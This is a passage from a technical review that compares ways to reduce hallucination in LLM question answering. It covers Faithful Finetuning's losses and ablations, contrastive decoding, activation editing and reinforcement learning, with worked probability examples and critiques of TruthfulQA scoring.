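# Reducing hallucination in question answering: training losses compared with decoding methods and activation editing

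## What a faithful answer is and where a method can act

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word, adds one word, and repeats until the answer ends. This procedure does not check whether the answer is true. For example, a model asked what happens to swallowed chewing gum may repeat the common but false belief that it stays in the digestive system for seven years (Sun, 2025, *CHAIR*). Researchers call such an answer a hallucination.

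A developer can try to reduce hallucinations in a finished model by training it further with a different loss (the number that training pushes down), changing how its predictions are turned into words, or editing the numbers inside the network while it runs. Papers report gains from all three approaches, often on the same benchmarks, but "fewer hallucinations" can mean different things in different papers.

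### Faithful to a source, or true of the world

In question answering, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses nearly the same definition. An answer is faithful if its evidence supports it, whether that evidence is a passage supplied with the question or a fact the model recalls from training. Factual correctness means agreement with the world, regardless of what a supplied passage says.

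Faithful answers are usually also factually correct. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with an exception, in which a passage names the former holder of an office. Suppose an old article names Adams as mayor of a town, Baker has since taken over, and a model is given the article and asks who the mayor is now. "Adams" is faithful to the article but false, while "Baker" is correct but unsupported by the article. If the question is instead who the mayor was according to the article, "Adams" is the right answer. A method that makes a model follow the supplied text more closely will therefore improve its answer to the second question and worsen its answer to the first. Whoever applies the method has to decide beforehand whether the supplied text should take priority over the model's own knowledge.

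*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as an answer that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. That answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. If the model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, because it contradicts the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction between hallucination and factual error.

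The narrow definition helps with diagnosis, because an out-of-date model and a model that invents things need different repairs. But the chewing-gum myth is all over the web, so an answer that repeats it is consistent with the model's training data and doesn't count as a hallucination under that definition. The wider definition suits a comparison of question-answering methods better, because much of the evidence for those methods comes from a test made of such myths.

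### Why a wrong answer comes out

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, because it has the fact but does not express it, or because it fails to use a passage that contains the answer. The first two causes arise in closed-book question answering, where the model must answer only from what it learned in training. The third arises in passage-based question answering, where the question comes with a text.

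Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated facts a model lacks from facts it holds but fails to express. They asked three small open models (of 7 to 9 billion parameters) each question six times. If the correct answer never appeared, they counted the fact as missing. If it appeared every time, they counted the fact as held and asked again with a changed prompt. Under the new prompt, a model answered incorrectly for between 4% and 24% of the facts it held. Prompts that already contained false answers produced the highest error rates, but even an instruction to be factual and precise caused errors. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under a neutral prompt, but placed it in the Pacific when given that instruction.

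Unexpressed facts and missing facts need different remedies. When Simhi and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to answer factually despite any faults in the surrounding text, the models got 9% to 51% of the unexpressed facts right, depending on the model and the test, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the missing ones. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should abstain, either by declining to answer or by marking the answer as not known.

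Which failure is more common depends heavily on the model's size. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text, cut off just before the key name or date, and checked whether it could supply the rest. A second version of this test was phrased as a question. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text: two in the original direction, such as where a band first played, and two reversed, such as which band first played at a certain club. To pass, the model had to answer each of the four correctly more than half the time.

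GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but leading models like these failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning first cut the failures to 11–12%. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the smallest model lacked 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, lacked 23%. The recall test is strict, since a fact counts as not recalled if the model fails even one reversed question. However, testing on Wikipedia favors models because their developers train on it, and results on a company's internal records would be very different. A result from a small model, where facts are often absent, may not carry over to a large one.

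Ignoring a passage is the hardest failure to summarize in one number, because results vary widely between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, researchers swapped a name inside an existing passage, and models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passage was fluent and coherent, and models followed it about 96% of the time. The paper's own experiment gave five models 450 factual questions, each with a short sentence asserting a false answer. When the sentence simply preceded the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 98.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 99.1%. When the model's own earlier answer was also in the conversation, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%, and models gave the false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Telling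 models to answer from their own knowledge lowered the rate further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model.

Current models, then, seldom ignore a passage when it is the only one supplied. But every passage in that experiment was false, so answers that followed the passage were faithful but factually wrong, as in the mayor example. Models' failure to reliably follow the source the task calls for is a bigger problem than their ignoring supplied text.

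### From activations to words

A model does not work with words directly. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{feed-forward}(\cdot)$$

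The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head adds information from earlier tokens, such as the country named in the question, to the running vector. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. All the intermediate vectors are called hidden activations, or just activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

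$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy example makes this concrete. Ask a model for the capital of Australia, and suppose that only three answers are possible, each a single token. The logits are 1.61 for Sydney, 1.39 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Their exponentials are 5, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are:

| Answer | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Canberra | 1.39 | 0.40 |
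| Melbourne | 0 | 0.10 |

The last step, decoding, picks a word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word, so it always answers Sydney. Random sampling in proportion to the probabilities would give Canberra in four answers out of ten. The model clearly has some information about the right answer, since Canberra's logit is only 0.22 below Sydney's. Once the model has produced "Sydney", it computes every later word with "Sydney" as part of its input, so an explanation that follows will tend to fit the mistake.

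Evidence suggests that real models are often in a similar position. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of a single attention head in LLaMA 7B. The probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's written answers. Judging a finished answer is easier than producing one, so the gap does not mean that the network held an unexpressed correct answer to 40% of the questions. But it does suggest that the activations carry information about truth that the model does not use when choosing its words.

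### The weights, the activations and the choice of word

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers in its matrices that otherwise stay fixed. The standard training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target word, summed over the words of the target answer. With Canberra as the target in the toy example, the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If training raises Canberra's probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the current probability minus the desired one, so a training step pushes Canberra's logit up and the other two down, in proportion to 0.60 for Canberra, 0.50 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne.

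Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to an already trained model, using example questions and answers. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use LoRA instead. LoRA keeps an original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$, where only $A$ and $B$ are trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this width to train Llama 2 7B to recall a fact and answer from it.

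Activation editing changes a model's internal vectors as it runs, without changing its weights. Typically, it adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer or head, using probes or examples to find a direction associated with true answers. Suppose such an edit raises Canberra's logit by 0.3. The exponentials become 5, 5.4 and 1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09, and greedy decoding now gives Canberra. This small edit was enough because Canberra's probability was already close to the top answer's. If Canberra's probability had started at 0.001, the same edit would have had no visible effect.

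A decoding method adjusts the logits or probabilities after the network has computed them and before a word is picked. Contrastive decoding, the main family, compares two predictions, one of them deliberately weaker or less informed, and favours words that are more probable in the better prediction than in the other.

Access to the model often determines which method can be used, before accuracy is considered. A company that rents a model through a text-only service cannot reach its activations and usually cannot see its full set of logits. Huang reviews 116 works on methods that need no retraining and on their foundations, including 48 on internal states and 23 on token scores. The review also covers methods that work outside the network, such as retrieving documents beforehand, revising a draft afterwards and deciding whether to answer at all. Retrieval is the obvious remedy for a missing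 fact, since editing the logits cannot supply a fact that neither the model nor its input contains.

Any of these changes can also disturb answers that were fine. One common gauge of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose training changes the toy model's probabilities from 0.50 to 0.30 for Sydney and from 0.40 to 0.60 for Canberra, and leaves Melbourne at 0.10. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is then 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0 ≈ 0.09. This change is desirable because it makes the correct answer, Canberra, more likely. Li and colleagues therefore measure the divergence on ordinary web text, where an edit meant to make answers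 more truthful should change little.

### How TruthfulQA and FACTOR score a model

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The benchmark is meant to test for falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried their first questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not filter. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

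An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also rate whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. True×Info multiplies the two rates. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) gives the example of a model that scores 72% because 80% of its answers are truthful and 90% are informative. The share of its answers that are both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Human judges are slow and costly, so most papers use language models fine-tuned on human ratings instead. Lin and colleagues found that their truth judge agreed with people on 90–96% of the answers from models it had not been trained on.

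The multiple-choice scores involve no writing. The tester takes the reference answers that come with each question, some true and some false, and computes the probability the model gives to each. Suppose the true answers to a question get 0.30 and 0.05, the false ones get 0.20 and 0.10, and the benchmark marks the 0.30 answer as the best. Following the definitions in Sun:

- MC1 asks whether the best true answer beats every false one. Since 0.30 is more than 0.20, MC1 is 1.
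- MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability: 0.35 divided by 0.65, or 0.54.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that beat every false one. The answer at 0.30 does and the answer at 0.05 does not, so MC3 is 0.5.

The final score in each case is the average over all questions. Papers do not all mean the same thing by these names, however. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which all the true answers beat all the false ones. The same four probabilities then give different results:

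| Score | Definition in Sun | Definition in *Quantized but Deceptive?* |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| MC3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The formula each paper used for MC2 or MC3 is worth checking, preferably in the code, before comparing figures across papers.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on which answers are listed. If the toy question about Australia listed Canberra as the only true answer and Melbourne as the only false one, the model would score 1 on MC1 but still write "Sydney" when generating its own answer.

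FACTOR, from *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023), tests text continuation instead of question answering. Each item has an opening passage and four possible next sentences, the original and three that a language model altered to make them false. One passage is about Donne, who was appointed the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The true continuation makes him Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and one of the false ones changes the year to 1987. The model gets the item right if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. Averaging matters because a sum, which TruthfulQA scoring normally uses, penalizes longer answers. Guessing at random would score 25%.

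FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from expert answers in fields such as medicine and law. Of the models that Muhlgay and colleagues tried, none larger than 66 billion parameters, the best reached 58% on the Wikipedia set and 68% on the news set. They also tested whether models that are better at ranking ready-made sentences write more factual text. They chose two models, one with the better FACTOR score and the other with the better perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text), and had people check 1,200 completions. The model with the better FACTOR score wrote the more factual text.

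## Training a model to recall a fact and answer from it

Faithful Finetuning, which Hu and colleagues proposed in June 2024, extends ordinary supervised fine-tuning by also training the model to write out a fact that settles the question and to answer from that fact. In their view, decoding methods only suppress unfaithful output and activation editing changes a model's behavior only implicitly, so they wanted a loss that models faithful answering explicitly. They tested it on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023.

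### Three losses from one example

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) originally built the training data, in *HaluEval*, to test whether language models can recognize hallucinations. They took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, along with the supporting text and right answers. ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer to each question in two ways and picked the more plausible one. One question asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. According to the supporting text, U.S. Highway 60 leads to a byway near Morehead, Kentucky, and Morehead lies along US 60, the Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70.

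Faithful Finetuning makes no use of the wrong answers in training. Each example is a triple of a question $q$, a supporting fact $k$ and the right answer $a$, and it yields three cross-entropy losses:

$$L_{QA} = -\log p(a \mid q) \qquad L_{R} = -\log p(k \mid q) \qquad L_{FQA} = -\log p(a \mid q, k)$$

The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second trains the model to write the fact from the question alone. The third adds the fact to the input and trains the model to produce the answer from it.

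The probability of writing a certain fact and then a certain answer is the probability of the fact times the probability of the answer given that fact. The last two losses therefore add up to a single loss for the pair:

$$L_R + L_{FQA} = -\log \left[\, p(k \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, k) \,\right] = -\log p(a, k \mid q)$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 when asked directly, writes the fact with probability 0.2, and answers correctly with probability 0.9 once it has the fact. The three losses are 0.92, 1.61 and 0.11, or 2.63 in all. The last two add up to −log(0.2 × 0.9), which is 1.71 when rounded only after adding. Most of the loss in this example comes from writing the fact, so training can lower the total most by improving that step. Raising the probability of the fact from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the total by 0.41, while raising the probability of the final answer from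 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.11.

Two of the paper's equations do not match its text. The equation that combines the two losses has $p(q \mid k)$ where it should have $p(k \mid q)$. This gives $p(a, q \mid k)$, the probability of the question and answer given the fact, but the method does not train a model to write questions. The equation for the complete loss also includes the fact loss twice. Implemented as printed, it would double the weight of fact recall, but the paper lists each loss once in its experiments, so the repetition is probably a mistake.

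### Extra weight on names and central words

Some words in a fact matter more than others. If a model writes "Interstate 65" for "Interstate 64", it has got the fact wrong, while "situated" for "located" does no harm. Hu and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on selected words by a weight:

$$L_{WCE} = -\sum_i w_i \log p(k_i \mid q, k_1, \dots, k_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is 1.1 for a selected word and 1 for any other. Hu and colleagues select words in two ways. The first uses spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, to find named entities (people, places, dates and the like), because earlier research on text generation had found that models fabricate these most often. The second uses the model's own attention, which gives a number for each pair of tokens showing how strongly the later one draws on the earlier. They pool these numbers by taking maxima, treat the result as a network of links,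 and rank the tokens with PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. A token ranks high if other high-ranking tokens draw on it. The top 30 tokens get the extra weight.

Another addition inserts each entity's type in front of it, so the label "date" comes just before the date itself. The label should narrow the candidates for the next word, making a city, for example, unlikely after "date". This idea comes from a hallucination detector called Focus. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested five detectors that, like Focus, rely on a model's uncertainty, and found that they are poor at locating the false parts of a text and flag too much. The same signals could still help in training, but these results make them a weak basis for a training method.

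The paper's pseudocode for selecting tokens contains another error. Its condition keeps tokens from the question and drops those from the fact, the reverse of what the text describes. Code that followed it would give no extra weight to any token in the fact.

Even with the condition corrected, a weight of 1.1 changes very little. In a ten-word fact with two entity words, those two words carry 20% of the total weight when all weights are equal, and 21.6% (2.2 out of 10.2) when theirs is 1.1. The PageRank selection weakens the effect further, because 30 tokens can be a large part of a short passage. If half the tokens get the extra weight, their share rises from 50% to 52.4%, and if all of them get it, the shares don't change.

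The weighted loss comes from machine translation, where Ailem, Liu and Qader (2021) used it in *Encouraging Neural Machine Translation to Satisfy Terminology Constraints* to make a system use prescribed terms from a glossary. They kept the weight at 1 for most of training and raised it to 2, higher than in Faithful Finetuning, for the last ten passes through the data. With the weighted loss, the share of prescribed terms in the output rose from 97.80% to 98.02% on one test set and from 96.55% to 96.84% on the other. Nearly all of their improvement over a plain system, which used 76.3% of the terms in the first set, came from marking the terms in the input and masking the source words.

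Other researchers have used much larger weights. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a classifier to flag invented names, and gives tokens inside the annotated entities a weight of 10 because ordinary tokens greatly outnumber them. In the ten-word fact, that weight would give the two entity words 71% of the total weight.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, November 2026) is a better test of the general idea. Heimann and Jacob found that in a set of housing-law questions, citations took up 81% of the training loss weight and answers only 5%. They sorted the tokens by role (answer, citation or surrounding prose) and gave each role an equal share of the weight, so an answer token counts about 16 times as much as a citation token. To test this weighting, they taught a 9-billion-parameter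 Qwen model 1,176 legal facts for which it had no confident answer. The scores for facts below measure how well the model ranks true cases above false ones, where 0.5 is chance. Citation recall is the share of cases in which the model ranks the right citation above nine real alternatives.

| Training | Taught facts | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.652 | 0.988 |
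| Equal share for each role | 0.760 | 0.983 |
| Loss on the answers only | 0.768 | 0.379 |

These are averages over three training runs, and the gap between ordinary and balanced training is many times the spread between runs. Methods that weight each token by how difficult or plausible it is for the model scored between 0.51 and 0.69 on the taught facts, so sorting words by role seems to matter. The gain was much smaller on questions outside the training set, from 0.576 to 0.603. Heimann and Jacob were teaching new facts, whereas Faithful Finetuning aims mainly to bring out facts the model already has. Still, their results suggest that weighting by word can work when it shifts a large part of the loss, which a weight of 1.1 does not do.

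### Ten modules out of 64

Hu and colleagues fine-tune only ten of the 64 attention and feed-forward modules in Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. To choose them, they train a probe on each module and pick the ten whose probes best separate truthful from untruthful answers. They took this selection procedure from TruthX, an activation-editing method.

LoRA with rank 16 adjusts only the matrix that produces the attention output in the chosen modules. For ten modules, this comes to about 1.3 million trained parameters, roughly 0.02% of the model. Feed-forward modules have no such matrix, so any among the ten would have stayed untrained. Training takes six passes through the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.00001, and finishes within 12 hours on one GPU.

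On TruthfulQA, training the ten selected modules gave better results than training all layers:

| Modules trained | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 50.31 | 71.85 | 45.30 |
| Ten selected | 51.29 | 72.97 | 45.79 |

Each figure is the highest the model reached at any point in training. The MC1 difference of 0.98 points amounts to 8 of the benchmark's 817 questions. The second row is identical to the best scores the paper reports elsewhere for a model trained with the ordinary answer loss and combined with TruthX, so this comparison apparently did not use the fact losses. It offers mild support for choosing modules by probe, but no evidence that this choice helps the complete method.

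### Whether the selected words say more about hallucination

Before training, Hu and colleagues checked whether their selected words were related to hallucination. They drew 300 items from HaluEval and labeled an item as hallucinating if the original Llama 2 gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. They then averaged the model's uncertainty over the words of the supporting fact, measuring it as the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the model gives many words similar probabilities. If the model hallucinates where it is unsure of the fact, the average should be higher for items labeled as hallucinating.

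The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation, was weak for all three averages. It was 0.2088 for the plain average, 0.2109 with extra weight on entities, and 0.2129 with the attention-based words added. All three correlations differ significantly from zero, but that test doesn't compare them with each other. With 300 cases, the margin of error on each is around 0.1, about 25 times the gain from weighting. The three averages use the same uncertainties with nearly the same weights, so they could hardly have given different results.

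Answer length may also distort the labels. The instructions for HaluEval let ChatGPT make a wrong answer about five words longer than the right one, and total probability penalizes longer answers, so some items may count as normal only because the wrong answer was long. The test does support the more basic idea that a model unsure of the supporting fact is somewhat more likely to prefer a false answer.

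### What the ablation supports

The main evidence for the individual losses is an ablation, an experiment that adds the parts of a method one at a time. Hu and colleagues ran it with TruthX switched on, which by itself scores 50.67 on MC1 and 70.94 on MC2. They used a single random seed and tested the model on TruthfulQA every ten training steps. For each combination of losses they then reported two checkpoints (saved states of the model), the one with the best MC1 and the one with the best MC2:

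| Losses used | MC1, best-MC1 checkpoint | MC2, same checkpoint | MC1, best-MC2 checkpoint | MC2, same checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.29 | 72.14 | 49.08 | 72.97 |
| Answer, answer from fact | 52.02 | 72.01 | 48.96 | 73.12 |
| Answer, answer from fact, fact | 51.77 | 73.18 | 51.77 | 73.18 |
| The same, extra weight on entities | 52.26 | 73.30 | 50.18 | 73.42 |
| The same, with entity types inserted | 51.29 | 72.46 | 49.33 | 74.32 |
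| Complete method | 51.65 | 73.15 | 51.41 | 74.00 |

The choice of checkpoint changes MC1 more than the choice of loss does. Scores in the first column range from 51.29 to 52.26, a difference of 8 questions at 0.12 points each. The model trained on answers alone got 419 questions right at one checkpoint and 401 at another from the same training run. For the combination in the second row, the two checkpoints are 25 questions apart.

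Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark score also inflates every row except TruthX's, which had no series of checkpoints to choose from. With 10,000 examples in batches of 128, six passes take about 470 steps, which gives around 47 checkpoints at one every 10 steps. The best of 47 fluctuating scores will look good even if training did not improve the model. A fair comparison would choose the checkpoint using separate questions, test it on TruthfulQA once, and repeat the training with several seeds.

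Within those limits, training on HaluEval probably adds something to TruthX, since every fine-tuned model beats TruthX alone on MC2, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. Most of this gain already appears with the ordinary answer loss. Training the model to answer from the fact raises the best MC1 by 6 questions but has no clear effect on MC2. The loss for writing the fact, which is the distinctive part of the method, lowers the best MC1 by 2 questions but raises MC2 at that checkpoint by 1.2 points. It also gives the only run in which one checkpoint is best on both scores, which is slight evidence in its favor.

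The ablation gives less support for the weighting. Extra weight on entities gains 4 questions at one checkpoint and loses 13 at the other. Inserting entity types produces the highest MC2 in the table but loses 8 questions on the best MC1. The complete method, which adds the attention-based words, scores below plain entity weighting on the best MC1. A developer who wanted to try Faithful Finetuning could reasonably start with only the three plain losses. However, the ablation doesn't show what the losses do on their own, because TruthX was on throughout. Without TruthX, the complete method answered one fewer question correctly than the original model on MC1.

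### Whether the model recalls a fact when it answers

Faithful Finetuning trains a model to write a fact and then answer, but the model doesn't write a fact when it is tested on TruthfulQA. Hu and colleagues give it six sample questions with answers, add the new question, and compute the probability of each listed answer directly after that question. The score depends only on $p(a \mid q)$, which the ordinary answer loss already trains. The other two losses can help only indirectly, by changing the weights that all three losses share.

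If training raised the probability of writing the fact in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the model would write both the fact and the right answer with probability 0.45 instead of 0.18, and the loss would drop by 0.92. But the probability of the right answer to a direct question would still be 0.4, so any score based on that probability would not change.

Learning to write a fact may well help a model answer questions directly, but it doesn't have to. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows in controlled experiments that models given identical training on the same new facts can differ in how well they retrieve them, depending on which forms of request they had practiced beforehand. Even a little practice with a form of request improved retrieval of facts that training had never presented in that form. Faithful Finetuning uses one form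 of request for the fact and another for the answer, so a separate test is needed to show whether practice with the first helps with the second.

The obvious test is whether the fine-tuned model answers more accurately when it writes its fact first, but Hu and colleagues don't report this comparison. If writing the fact helped, the method would have a use that its TruthfulQA scores cannot show.

### Letting the model write the fact first

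In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, which predates Faithful Finetuning, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models to recite a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. Their example is a student who has to name the tenth decimal of π. No textbook states that fact in a sentence, but many print the digits in order, so the student can recite them and count to the tenth. Likewise, a recited passage is closer than a bare answer to the text a model saw in training.

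On HotpotQA, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters answered 20.5% of questions exactly right when asked directly, 23.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 26.5% with recitation. The last two figures are fairer to compare because both come from a majority vote over 20 samples. Sun and colleagues also trained models to recite by generating questions for Wikipedia passages and teaching the models to produce each passage from its question. This is close to the fact loss in Faithful Finetuning, except that the model then uses the passage to answer. *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024) makes recall part of the output format. A special token marks the start of each recalled fact, and LoRA training teaches the model when to use the token.

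If a model answers more accurately after writing out facts, the facts may not be the cause, because a longer output also gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the two effects in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose written reasoning can be turned off. With reasoning off, the model correctly answered 20.6% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. When they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose to 26.2%, not far below the 27.9% they report for ordinary reasoning.

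The content of the recalled facts also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered wrongly at first, but correctly when given its own list of the first nine.

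Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning helps mainly by making it easier for a model to recall facts it has already stored. They note that reasoning could also help by exploring more candidate answers, or by deducing a fact the model never stored. For example, a model might work out where Oasis first played from knowing that the band came from Manchester and that a certain Manchester club hosted new bands. If they are right about the main effect, training a small model to write facts before answering will do little for the many facts it lacks.

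Writing a fact first is also risky because the fact may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 reasoning samples per question. When all the facts in a sample were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and false answers. The gap narrowed but remained when they compared samples for the same question. Keeping only samples with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second, but this would have required checking every fact with a web search.

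### Rewarding the right answer instead

Recent work on recall mostly uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed target texts. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores the final answers, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *SSRL* (2025) applies this to a model that writes its own search results instead of using a real search engine.

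Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on separate copies of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The fine-tuning used the model's own reasoning, limited to cases that ended in a right answer. Both copies trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA, where the original model answered 60.1% correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 63.8% and reinforcement learning to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 31.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 34.9% with reinforcement learning. The reasoning was only slightly longer after reinforcement learning and did not look better to Ma and Hewitt. Often the model reached the right answer sooner.

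A model may not need to write out a fact at all. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer directly, with no reasoning, and removed every test question that asked for a fact from the training set. The table gives the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
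| Supervised, reference answers | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 |
| Supervised, the model's own right answers | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 |
| Preference optimisation | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

The second row uses the same kind of training as the ordinary answer loss in Faithful Finetuning, and it changed accuracy by between −0.7 and 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and by about 15 on a model ten times larger. Most of the newly correct answers were already within the original model's reach. When the original model had produced the right answer in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, training fixed about half of the failures, but when the right answer had never appeared, it fixed only 6% to 13%. On SimpleQA, where the models answered about 4% or 5% of questions correctly, no method helped much. Yang and colleagues conclude that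 reinforcement learning mainly makes known facts easier to reach and adds few new ones. In the toy example about Australia's capital, reinforcement learning would move Canberra from second place to first.

These results weaken the case for teaching recall by imitation, at least for short factual questions. But rewarding only the final answer also reinforces false facts in the model's reasoning when that answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six open models trained this way and found that between 25% and 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact. To measure the effect of reinforcing them, they turned the false facts into multiple-choice questions. The models picked a false fact 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded it. For false facts from questions outside the training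 set, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the false fact later in its reasoning made almost no difference.

After being rewarded for the false fact, the models also abstained less, choosing "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was correct. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model, a common safeguard, reduced the memorization by only 0.52 points. A multiple-choice test doesn't show how often a model would repeat these falsehoods unprompted, though Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability of writing them rose.

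Faithful Finetuning avoids this problem because its target facts come from Wikipedia, not from the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer can get similar protection by checking each sentence of the reasoning and rewarding only the true ones. This takes a lot of work when the reasoning is long, and the developer must decide how to score a false sentence that the model later corrects. Penalizing every false statement might discourage the model from considering and rejecting wrong answers, which helps it in mathematics and programming.

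## Training on wrong answers as well as right ones

Faithful Finetuning doesn't use the wrong answers in HaluEval. Cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the right answer. Because probabilities sum to 1, this lowers the total probability of all other answers, but not necessarily that of the most plausible wrong one.

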